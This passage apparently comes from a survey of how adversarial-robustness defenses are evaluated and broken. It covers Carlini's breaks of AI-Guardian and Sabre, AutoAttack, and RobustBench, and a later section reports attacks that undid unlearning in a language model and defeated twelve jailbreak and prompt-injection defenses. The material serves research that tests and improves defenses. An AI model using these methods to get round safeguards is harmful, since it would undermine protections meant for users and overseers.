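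1. To find which pixels the pattern covers, he submitted a black image and then 784 others, each with a single bright pixel. If the output did not change, the pattern was hiding that pixel.
2. To find the shuffling, he ran ten steps of PGD on the public network from every digit toward every other. Because the network had learned to turn a 3 into an 8 when the pattern was present, that change was easier to produce than any other.
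3. To find the pattern itself, he adjusted a trial pattern by gradient descent until the public network's outputs matched those of the defended system.

Carlini tested each stage on 100 networks with different secrets, and it worked every time. Once he knew the secrets, he could attack the defense like an ordinary network. On the designers' released models, at a budget of 0.25, the attack produced the wrong digit of his choice 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0%. He summarized the result as a fall from 98% to 8%, evidently counting only the chosen digit as a success. The designers acknowledged that the attack fools their defense.

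A reader could have predicted trouble from the 2019 checklist, since Carlini lists five items that the paper fails. The whole defense depended on a secret, but its designers had not tried to extract it. Their graphs also contained impossible results. Attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when the attacker could change each pixel by at least twice its range. (Carlini gives the budget as 2.0 in the paper and 2.5 in the later blog post.) On MNIST, one variant of PGD succeeded 20% of the time at a budget of 0.75 but under 10% at a budget of 1.0, even though the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does.

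The designers also reported that an attacker who replaced the central 90% of an image would succeed less than 15% of the time. Carlini calls this impossible in the blog post but only exceptionally unlikely in the paper, since a network could in theory learn to recognize digits from their margins.

Carlini suggested that the research community, and the IEEE symposium in particular, develop better processes for catching these oversights.

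### Sabre

A year later the symposium accepted *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024), which proposed filtering adversarial noise out of an image and reconstructing the image before a network classifies it. One of the paper's graphs showed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.5, where no model can exceed about 11%.

They also reported that the defended model was more accurate under attack (94%) than without one (83%). When Carlini questioned this, they replied that Sabre removes noise from the images and so makes them easier to classify. Carlini answered that an attacker who left the images alone would do more damage than the attacks in the paper. The model's accuracy under those attacks is therefore not evidence of robustness.

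Carlini traced the problem to the evaluation code. Diallo and Patras had applied BPDA, which replaces the real derivative with an approximate one, to Sabre's whole transformation of the image. BPDA is meant for steps without a usable derivative, but this transformation had one, so the approximation only weakened the attack. Carlini removed the approximation by changing one line, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

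Diallo and Patras responded that their first code release had been incomplete, and published a new version. The new code rounded the pixel values, a step the paper had not described. The number of decimal places depended on the budget, and at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 the code rounded to whole numbers, leaving only pure black and pure white. Rounding is a standard case for BPDA, but the new code did not apply BPDA to this step. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the second version.

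Diallo and Patras said that the paper left out the rounding because it was not fundamental to their method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini replied that the paper had to describe the rounding if Sabre is secure only with it, and that if the rounding is unnecessary, the version without it should have withstood attack.

After the second break, Diallo and Patras said that the code needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini wrote to them six times in six weeks to ask for the new code, a description of the change, or the place in the paper where they had described it, and received none of these. He then asked the symposium's program chairs for help and exchanged several messages with them, but got no new information. He published his findings on May 6, 2024, two weeks before the conference.

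The new code arrived in late May with about 300 lines changed, and *Sabre* described none of these changes either. Carlini broke the defense a third time by disabling one line. The symposium published *Sabre* in its proceedings.

Most of this account comes from Carlini, including the replies he attributes to the other side. Anyone can check the technical part by applying the first two changes, which he printed in full, to the code.

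A frozen version of the code would have prevented much of the dispute. Under its 2027 rules, USENIX expects code from every author who can supply it and forbids any change to the code during review. The IEEE symposium also forbids changes after the deadline, but it only strongly encourages authors to submit code.

### Why the reviewers missed it

Carlini blames reviewers' overwork, lack of expertise or both, and he has some sympathy for them. Reviewers are volunteers, and many have just spent two months finishing their own paper when they are given a stack of others to review. The conferences are also growing. The IEEE symposium now accepts so many papers that it expects to give each speaker only five to seven minutes, and both conferences have had to limit how many papers one person may submit.

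Overwork is only part of the explanation. The result was in a graph, and someone who knows the gray-picture argument needs only a minute to apply it, so even an exhausted expert would probably have noticed the problem. A reviewer from another specialty might have missed it even when well rested.

Carlini guesses that people do not realize how hard the problem is. If he had to review a claimed proof that P = NP, he would know to be suspicious and to ask for an expert. Reviewers do not seem to react the same way to a claim that a new filter has nearly solved adversarial examples. He estimates that hundreds or even thousands of people could have broken these defenses. If so, the difficulty is getting such papers to the right reviewers, and a program chair could help by sending every defense paper to at least one person who has broken a defense.

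The lack of a formal requirement for adaptive attacks matters less than it might seem. Diallo and Patras had used BPDA, which researchers invented to attack defenses like theirs, so a reviewer would probably have accepted their evaluation as meeting such a requirement, even though the attack failed because of a bug. A requirement might have helped with AI-Guardian, since its designers would have had to explain why nobody could extract the secret.

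A narrower rule would have caught both papers. A conference could require authors to extend the graph of accuracy against perturbation budget until accuracy falls to chance, and to explain any point where accuracy rises. Reviewers could check this without knowing how to attack a defense. Treating the rule as a formality would do little harm, because no sound evaluation on MNIST can give more than about 11% accuracy at a budget of 0.5.

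These two papers do not show how often reviewers fail. Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because it was obviously insecure, and defenses that reviewers rejected for lacking an adaptive attack rarely become known. Most weak evaluations are also harder to spot than these. Of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied, the one based on error-correcting codes would have failed the narrower rule on its published figures. For most of the others, the weakness appeared only after someone devised a better loss or search, which a reviewer with a few weeks and many papers to read is unlikely to do.

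## Papers that break published defenses

When reviewers miss a flaw in a defense, researchers usually expose it later by attacking the published version. A defense-breaking paper is one whose main result is that published defenses fail.

Papers on new attack methods also report successes against published defenses, but mainly to show that the method works. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), for example, proposes a new kind of gradient descent and tests it on several published detectors. A replication study repeats an experiment to check its numbers, while a defense-breaking paper can show that a better attack gives a different number even if the original ones replicate. Vulnerability reports help a product's maker fix a flaw, but most research defenses have no users to protect, so breaking one mainly corrects the scientific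 record.

Some papers fit more than one description. Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA and also broke most of the defenses they tested.

### What makes a break fair

A fair break stays within the threat model that the defense's inventors chose. On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues made their task harder than necessary by targeting a randomly chosen wrong class, because some ImageNet classes are so similar that misclassifying a German shepherd as a Doberman would prove little.

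The attackers must also have a faithful copy of the defense, which can be hard to get. For *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of whether AI systems can break defenses, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers that described varied defenses and came with code. They spent a few hours on each but could reproduce only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. They warn that a successful attack on one of their copies does not definitively break the original defense, since they may have chosen poor settings or simplified the defense.

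Attackers should contact a defense's developers before publishing. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the developers of all thirteen defenses before submitting their paper and offered them code or adversarial images to check the results. Contacting developers also helps attackers find their own errors. Stanislav Fort's reply to the first attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere* exposed a bug that had let the attack exceed its budget.

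Finally, attackers should release their code. Athalye and colleagues published their rebuilt versions of the defenses as well as the attacks. Carlini said in a 2019 keynote talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, that errors are acceptable in evaluating a defense but not in evaluating an attack. A better attack can correct inventors who overestimate their defense, but if attackers wrongly report a break, people may abandon a sound idea, and nobody has much reason to look at it again.

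### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017) provided an early model for such papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Researchers had found it so hard to classify adversarial images correctly that many were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner took the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the approach and tested each detector against three attackers. The first attacker did not know that the detector existed. The second knew everything about it. The third knew its type and how its designers had trained it, but had to train a substitute on other data and hope that an attack on the substitute would transfer to the original.

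Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, and their inventors did not supply any on request, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them. They checked several of the copies by running the older, weaker attacks that the inventors had used. Two detectors that rely on a trained network caught nearly 100% of the images these attacks produced, as their inventors had reported.

A stronger attack was enough to show that six of the ten were much less effective than claimed, even when the attacker did not know about the detector. To defeat the rest, the attacker had to fool the classifier and the detector together. Carlini and Wagner combined the two into a single classifier, G, with one extra class, "adversarial". The ordinary classes keep their logits, and the extra class gets the score

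$$s(x)=\big(1+D(x)\big)\,\max_j z_j(x)$$

where z_j is the logit of ordinary class j and D is the detector's output, which is positive when it raises an alarm. Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 10. If the detector's output is 0.5, the extra class scores 15 and wins. If the output is −0.5, the extra class scores 5 and loses. An attack that makes G choose a particular wrong class therefore fools the classifier without setting off the detector, and an existing attack can run on G as if it were an ordinary network.

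They measured robustness by the average Euclidean distance an attack had to move an image. For scale, turning four pixels from black to white gives a distance of 2 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An effective detector would force attackers to make visible changes.

| What the detector does | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier | MNIST | Distance rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
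| Trains a separate network to spot adversarial images | MNIST | Distance rises from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Trains a network on the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | Distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Looks for unusual values in an image's least important components | MNIST | Attack succeeds without changing those components |
| Discards all but the most important components | MNIST | Less robust than an ordinary image network |
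| Checks the components of inner layers | Both | False alarms on 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean photographs |
| Compares a set of images with a clean set | Both | Misses sets made up entirely of adversarial images |
| Checks whether an image's inner features are typical of its class | MNIST | Distance rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Switches off parts of the network at random and compares predictions | MNIST | Distance rises from 2.05 to 3.68 |
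| Blurs the image first | MNIST | No increase in distance |

The detector in the fourth row failed because its inventors mistook a property of the MNIST dataset for a property of adversarial examples. The detector uses principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. The inventors had found that adversarial digits contain unusually large amounts of the last patterns, which hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the image. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black frame, so the border pixels are almost always zero, and the last patterns consist mostly of those pixels. Adversarial changes brighten the border slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such frame, the difference between clean and adversarial images disappeared.

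The detector that switches off parts of the network was the only one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner said they had not completely broken. Their first attack on it used a combined classifier like G, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They found that the detector computed its score from probabilities instead of logits, which made the combined function hard to optimize. They then looked for images that fooled many copies of the network at once, each with random parts switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took changes about five times as large as before, though people still could not see them.

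The 2019 checklist later repeated some of their advice. They also told designers to test on datasets besides MNIST and to release their code. They admitted that much of this might seem obvious, but most of the papers they examined had followed none of it.

### Acceptance at the main conferences

Carlini and Wagner presented the ten breaks at a workshop, which is smaller and less prestigious than a main conference. A year later, ICML 2018 gave one of its two Best Paper Awards to the paper in which Athalye and colleagues broke most of the ICLR 2018 defenses. Breaking defenses could therefore earn the field's highest recognition. But Athalye and colleagues also identified a common cause of the failures and introduced new techniques, so even people with no interest in those particular defenses would have considered the paper a contribution.

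The NeurIPS 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on thirteen defenses is a better test of how reviewers value the breaks themselves, because it used only known tools. In the public reviews, one reviewer, who claimed long experience in security, called the paper important because it "shows the low quality of adversarial ML defense publications that are accepted". The same reviewer wanted a much more exact account of what each attacker could do, and thought security researchers would not take the paper seriously without one.

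Another reviewer doubted that the contribution was significant. Earlier papers had already shown that defenses fail against stronger attacks, and EOT, BPDA or better settings for PGD had broken most of the thirteen. This reviewer praised the attackers for corresponding with the defenses' inventors, but suggested covering only a few interesting defenses in the main text, perhaps those that had required a new idea to break. A third reviewer asked for general strategies for later researchers, and warned that authors might keep neglecting strong attacks, intentionally or not.

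According to the meta-review, reviewers had mixed opinions on the paper by Tramèr and colleagues at first. After several rounds of discussion, they tended to agree that it "has its value although being not perfect", and the conference accepted it.

The objection about novelty is accurate, but it describes the paper's main finding. Anyone deciding whether to trust a defense should worry more if an old attack breaks it than if a new one does, because the defense's inventors could have tried the old attack themselves. A reviewer looking for new techniques will give more weight to the new attack. Reporting only the interesting cases would also have weakened the evidence, because readers could not have seen that every selected defense failed.

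In the 2019 talk, Carlini said that breaking a defense is useful but teaching a lesson is better. By his account, researchers had learned about gradient masking from the broken defenses of 2016, about attack objectives and adversarial examples that transfer between models from those of 2017, and about obfuscated gradients from the ICLR 2018 defenses. For 2019 he put only question marks. After breaking the thirteen defenses, Carlini wrote that they had failed in basically the same way as earlier ones and held no deep new lesson.

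### What happens to a single flawed paper

Carlini and colleagues observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that the academic community typically does not consider breaking a single defense a research contribution. Published attack papers instead tend to identify new kinds of failure and break eight, nine, ten or thirteen defenses at once.

Breaking many defenses in one paper shows that a problem is widespread and spares readers a stream of nearly identical papers. But a flawed defense may not be broken until someone has collected enough others, and some are never included. When Tramèr and colleagues expected two defenses to fail for the same reason, they studied only one. Researchers who need a publication are least likely to attack a defense with an ordinary flaw.

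Outsiders seem never to have tested many of the published defenses. Carlini estimated in 2020 that the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received between 50 and 100 papers proposing defenses. Five years later, Carlini and colleagues counted just over thirty published defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective. Their count may be incomplete, but unless it is far too low, outsiders have not tested most of the defenses those conferences accepted.

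Researchers can partly avoid the problem by attacking a design that many defenses share. In *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, Jatho (2026) studied defenses that add a "none of the above" class, similar to the extra class in the first row of the table. Jatho explains how eight existing attacks fail against such defenses and adapts them. The adapted attacks are public, so anyone who proposes another defense of this type can run them.

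Breaking a defense rarely changes the original publication. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no way to attach a correction. Nobody can force authors to withdraw a paper, and voluntary withdrawal is unusual even when they admit the mistake. Security conferences can be just as reluctant to act. The IEEE symposium published *Sabre* in its proceedings although Carlini had already broken it. Sometimes authors correct themselves in a later paper, as two inventors of defensive distillation did, but someone who reads only the first paper will not see the correction.

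Retraction would be too harsh for most papers whose defenses were later broken. The researchers usually reported the results of their own attacks honestly but drew the wrong conclusions from them. A note on the paper's conference page, with a link to the attack that broke the defense, would be enough to warn readers.

Researchers still cite broken defenses, but not necessarily because they believe the claims. Carlini and colleagues cite the papers behind the blurring detector and the input transformations as examples of filtering, a common kind of defense, though Carlini had helped to break both. It is more worrying when a critique gets much less attention than the paper it criticizes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a published critique of one well-known paper about the causes of adversarial examples had only 2% as many citations as the paper. That is a single case, and they acknowledge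 that much of their argument rests on anecdotes and personal experience.

One proposal is for machine learning conferences to create a separate track for refutations and critiques, with its own peer review, in which the criticized paper's authors could take part. Reviewers of a new paper have only a few weeks, while critics can take as long as they need. The track could publish a break of a single defense because that defense matters, even if the attack uses no new technique. It would need reviewers who understand attacks, and they are already scarce, with NeurIPS receiving more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. But checking a break is much easier than checking a claim of robustness, because a reviewer can run the defense on the adversarial images and see whether it fails.

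### Privacy, unlearning and language models

Researchers have also broken published defenses in other parts of machine learning. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined five defenses against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They adapted a strong attack to each defense, aimed it at the most exposed records, and found that earlier tests had underestimated the leakage about tenfold.

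Part of that gap comes from measuring something different, because the earlier tests had averaged over all records. Aerni and colleagues justify the change with a deliberately useless defense that announces whether one chosen person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. Even the best attack on it satisfies

$$\text{TPR}\le\text{FPR}+\frac{1}{|D|}$$

where TPR is the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies, FPR is the share of other records that the attacker wrongly claims were used, and |D| is the number of records in the test. With 50,000 records, the attacker's advantage is at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defense looks almost perfectly private. The person whose record it exposes has no privacy at all.

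In machine unlearning, developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested a leading method called RMU. It had cut one model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After they trained the model further on ten examples that did not contain the removed material, its accuracy rose to 61.6%. Those examples could hardly have taught it the answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

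RMU's inventors had assumed an attacker who can only query the model, while Łucki and colleagues could change its weights, a difference they acknowledge. Their result was therefore not a break in the strict sense. The inventors had also reported that training on the removed material brings the knowledge back. But the result refutes the stronger idea that unlearning erases knowledge, and it matters in practice for any model whose weights people can download.

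Security conferences now publish this kind of work on language models too. USENIX Security 2026 accepted *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations broke twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. A preprint from October 2025 described the paper as under review, but no reviews of an earlier submission appear to be public, so it is unclear whether anyone repeated the objection from 2020. The paper is open to that objection because the researchers say they are not proposing a fundamentally new attack. They argue that existing ideas are sufficient when attackers apply them carefully and adapt them to the defense. They followed each defense's original test procedure, added some tests of their own, and checked by hand that their attacks had not merely exploited weaknesses in the scoring.

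## AutoAttack and RobustBench: a fixed test and a public ranking

Results from adaptive attacks are hard to compare. If one paper reports robust accuracy of 55% and another 50%, the first defense may be stronger, or its inventors may have attacked it less skillfully. Two public tools are meant to make such figures comparable. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks in the same way on every model, and RobustBench, a leaderboard, ranks models mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

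Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 checklist could test their defenses badly, and they blamed the lack of a reliable procedure that didn't need new settings for each defense. They therefore designed AutoAttack so that users have no settings to adjust.

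### PGD that adjusts its own steps

Ordinary PGD needs someone to choose a step size, and its success depends heavily on that choice. With a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so a longer run adds little. Croce and Hein wrote a version called Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. A run of 100 steps works as follows:

1. Set the step size to twice the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8 the first steps have a size of 16, enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other.
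2. Take PGD steps, letting each one keep part of the direction of the step before.
3. Check progress after 22 steps, and again after 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
4. At each check, halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change then.
5. After halving, return to the image with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

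At the first check, for example, the step size stays at 16 only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. The attack explores the whole range of allowed images in the long first stretch and uses the shorter, later stretches to refine the best image found.

When all the attacks used the usual training loss, APGD did better than the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models. The average gain was small. APGD lowered average robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the strongest fixed-step version. Changing APGD's loss as well lowered the average to 48.53%.

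### A loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits

AutoAttack runs APGD with two losses. One is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient can round to zero when a model's logits are very large, as happened with defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner had avoided this by using the difference between two logits. But that difference still grows with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient again. Croce and Hein divide it by a second difference:

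$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{w-t}{a-c}$$

Here t is the logit of the true class, w is the highest logit of any other class, and a and c are the highest and third-highest logits overall. Suppose the true class has a logit of 8 and the next two classes have 6 and 3. The loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4. The loss becomes positive only when the model misclassifies the image. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time and tries nine of them.

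The second loss can make an attack much stronger. One CIFAR-10 defense classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. APGD reduced that to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with the second loss. The gradient of the cross-entropy had been zero at almost every pixel value, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

### Two attacks of other kinds

The other half of AutoAttack consists of two existing attacks that search differently, so they are less likely to fail on the same defenses.

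FAB searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, and it succeeds if that change fits within the budget. At each step it approximates the boundary between the true class and the target class as flat and moves the image toward it. FAB needs gradients, but it can still work on some models with masked gradients.

Square Attack needs no gradients, so it can succeed where they are useless. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image, looks at the class scores the model returns, and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to a mistake.

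Croce and Hein ran all four attacks on 49 deterministic models from recent machine learning and computer vision conference papers. The table shows how each attack did on its own.

| Attack | Effort per image | Models on which it beat the published figure | Largest gap to the best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| APGD with the new loss | 100 steps toward each of 9 classes | 45 of 49 | Under 12 points |
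| FAB | 100 steps toward each of 9 classes | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

APGD with the new loss was the most reliable of the four attacks, but Square Attack lowered accuracy below the published figure on all nine MNIST models and was usually the strongest attack on them.

Together, the four attacks gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 models. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the one model without a drop, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the original figure, which the defense's inventors had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, and several newer defenses that had been presented as better scored well below it.

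AutoAttack used no knowledge of any particular defense, so these results are strong evidence that many authors had tested their defenses carelessly. The results may understate the problem, because some authors did not reply to requests for their models or could not supply them.

### Scoring each image by its worst result

AutoAttack takes the worst result across its attacks on each image, as recommended in the 2019 checklist. If one attack breaks 40 of 100 images and another breaks a different 40, robust accuracy is 20%, compared with 60% under either attack alone.

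Athalye and colleagues had already recommended this in 2018. DeepSec, an earlier benchmark, instead averaged the attacks' results, which would give 60% in the example. Carlini criticized DeepSec for this averaging.

Different attacks break many of the same images, but usually not all of the same ones. One defense in the re-evaluation kept an accuracy of 33.61% under APGD with the new loss, 31.19% under FAB, and 29.35% under all four attacks together. To save time, the attacks run one after another, and each receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break, which does not affect the score.

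### RobustBench and its rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., NeurIPS 2021) describes the leaderboard built on AutoAttack. An earlier site, RobustML, collected robustness claims and relied on outsiders to submit attacks, but too few did. RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, so every verified entry has at least one independent result.

A separate ranking exists for each combination of dataset and threat model, all with white-box access:

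- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a max-norm budget of 8/255
- ImageNet with a max-norm budget of 4/255
- CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5

Other rankings measure accuracy on images with fog, blur and similar damage, without an attacker. All the rankings cover image classifiers, whose answers are easy to mark right or wrong. A comparable ranking of language models would first need an agreed way to judge their answers.

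RobustBench excludes three kinds of defense because AutoAttack cannot test them reliably. If a model's gradients are zero for most inputs, as with thermometer encoding, an attacker needs BPDA with an approximation that suits the defense. If a model is random, its prediction for the same image can vary, which changes the meaning of robust accuracy, and averaging gradients with EOT is not always enough. If a model runs an optimization on each image before classifying it, computing gradients through that process is difficult or takes a great deal of computation.

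These rules could keep out a good defense. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer a narrower ranking with reliable scores. They say they will relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds of defense.

To add a model, its developers fill in a form on the project's public code page. They must have published a paper about the method and must share the trained weights with the maintainers, though not necessarily with the public. Developers who have run AutoAttack themselves can get a temporary entry without sharing weights, but the maintainers mark it as unverified and may remove it.

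Anyone may also attack a listed model and submit the result, so adaptive attacks can correct the fixed test. If another attack yields a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard also shows the lower figure, in a separate column for the worst result from all known evaluations.

AutoAttack also prints a warning that it may have overestimated a model's robustness if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. When a black-box attack like Square Attack adds much to white-box attacks, it is a sign of gradient masking. The maintainers added the warning after testing k-Winners-Take-All, on which Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten further points. AutoAttack left that defense with 18.50% accuracy, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced this to 7.40%.

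### The standings

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 models in the max-norm ranking for CIFAR-10, up from 63 in the 2021 paper. All of them date from 2018 to 2024. The data published with *RobustBench* put these six at the top:

| Rank | Model | Published | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues, larger network | ICML 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
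| 2 | MeanSparse, larger network | June 2024 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller network | ICML 2024 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | Peng and colleagues | BMVC 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | Wang and colleagues | ICML 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS | August 2024 | 95.19% | 69.71% |

The record has risen by about 30 points since the model of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 44.04%. Most of this gain is probably real progress, because the models near the top still mostly rely on adversarial training, which has withstood years of attacks, with more data and larger networks.

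MeanSparse modifies a network after training by suppressing small variations in its internal values. Bunzel reports that the second-place model, which uses MeanSparse, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, the highest in the ranking. The table lists 73.10%, so a later attack must have reduced the model's accuracy by over two points more than AutoAttack did, moving it below the model of Bartoldson and colleagues.

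MeanSparse did worse on another network, the model of Peng and colleagues. It raised the AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%, a record at the time, but the ranking now lists the modified model at 68.94%, about two points below the original model's score. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because outsiders have a stronger reason to attack a new record holder than the older model it was built from. But it shows that a one-point gain under AutoAttack is weak evidence of better robustness.

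The ranking lists each model's accuracy on unaltered images, but not what a similar network achieves without adversarial training, so it doesn't show how much the training reduces that accuracy. Bunzel added that comparison and found an average loss of 7.59 points in accuracy for the CIFAR-10 models in this ranking. About half of the comparisons across four rankings used a related network because no figure existed for the same one.

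### Random defenses and defenses that optimize at test time

To adapt AutoAttack to randomized defenses, Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over 20 random draws before each step of APGD and kept a change in Square Attack only if it helped on average over 20 queries. They left out FAB because its adversarial images lie so close to the boundary between classes that a little randomness can undo the attack. In all nine tests on randomized defenses, the modified AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy below the published figure, and in seven it did so by more than ten points. One defense's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

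Test-time defenses are harder to evaluate. They adjust the image or the network for each new input, usually by gradient descent, before giving an answer. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-evaluated nine of them on CIFAR-10, comparing each with the same network without its test-time step.

| What the defense does | Slowdown | Earlier robust accuracy | New robust accuracy | Same network without it |
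|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation inside the network | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects the values in the inner layers | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Moves the image away from every class at once | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the network's first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Adjusts the image until altered copies get similar answers | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
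| Takes one corrective step guided by a second network | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Adjusts the image until a detector rates it as clean | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Adjusts the image by comparing it with other images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The budget was 8/255, except for the defense that corrects inner layers, where it was 2/255. That defense's inventors had reported 50%. Croce, Gowal and colleagues had to rebuild it, and they measured 34.5% on their copy using the original kind of attack.

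Four of the nine defenses made an already robust network less robust. The defense that adds and removes noise gave an undefended network some protection, but less than ordinary adversarial training, and it took 176 times as long to classify an image.

One of the defenses only raises the network's confidence in its first answer. It almost never changes that answer, so it cannot correct mistakes, and any measured gain must come from disrupting the attack. An attack that uses only the predicted label, and so is unaffected by confidence scores, left accuracy at 66.6% with and without the defense. Adversarial images made on the undefended network lowered accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

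AutoAttack gave misleading results on some of these defenses because of how people used it. The original test of the differential-equation defense used AutoAttack to make adversarial images on the bare network, then gave them to the defended one. But when AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original. It failed to fool the bare network on 53.9% of the images, so more than half were unaltered, and the defended network classified most of those correctly. Croce, Gowal and colleagues repeated this test and measured 60.9% accuracy for the defended network. When they instead kept the altered images with the highest loss, even if those images had not fooled the bare network, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

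No single attack worked best on all nine defenses. For the defense that compares altered copies, the researchers averaged gradients over all the intermediate images it produces. For the one that removes noise, they used the real gradient, averaged over 200 random draws. That defense's inventors had used BPDA even though the real gradient was available, the same mistake that later weakened the evaluation of Sabre.

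They recommend first comparing any such defense with the same network without it, using both black-box and white-box attacks, and always trying an attack designed for the defense. RobustBench's rule against optimization at test time therefore seems justified, though its maintainers have not applied it strictly. Its published data include a version of the differential-equation defense, ranked 17th with 64.20% robust accuracy.

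### Does a fixed test help or mislead?

Croce and Hein intended AutoAttack as a "minimal test for any new defense", not as a replacement for adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues, who broke thirteen defenses in the same year, held that nobody could automate adaptive attacks.

One reviewer of their paper asked how many of the thirteen had really needed a tailored attack, since better settings for PGD had been enough for many of them. Another reviewer, after seeing the reply of Tramèr and colleagues, concluded that their attacks did better than AutoAttack "in many cases". For three of the defenses, the published figures allow a rough comparison:

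| Defense | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 0.16% |
| Fixed target for each class | 0.00% | Under 0.5% |
| ME-Net | 18.2% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 26.3% | 32% |

The comparison is rough because the two teams' starting figures differ by up to seven points, so they may have tested different versions. Still, AutoAttack would have shown that the original claims for all three defenses were overstated. It did about as well as the tailored attack on one, better on a version of another, and much worse on k-Winners-Take-All. AutoAttack isn't designed to test some of the other thirteen defenses, such as the one for speech and those that reject suspicious images.

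A fixed test catches many careless evaluations with little effort, so reviewers have good reason to ask for it whenever it applies. But a good score is much less informative than a bad one. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, for example, kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 11.3% under an attack designed for it. Its random noise, however, would have made it ineligible for RobustBench.

Another danger of a public ranking is that researchers can tune their defenses to the test, even without cheating. Suppose a researcher tries ten versions of a defense, all with a true robust accuracy of 50%, and AutoAttack overestimates that accuracy by zero to six points, depending on the version. The researcher publishes the version with the highest score, which is the one AutoAttack overestimates most. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues foresaw this problem and invite outside attacks because of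 it. The correction to MeanSparse shows that the invitation can work, but it depends on volunteers, as RobustML did.

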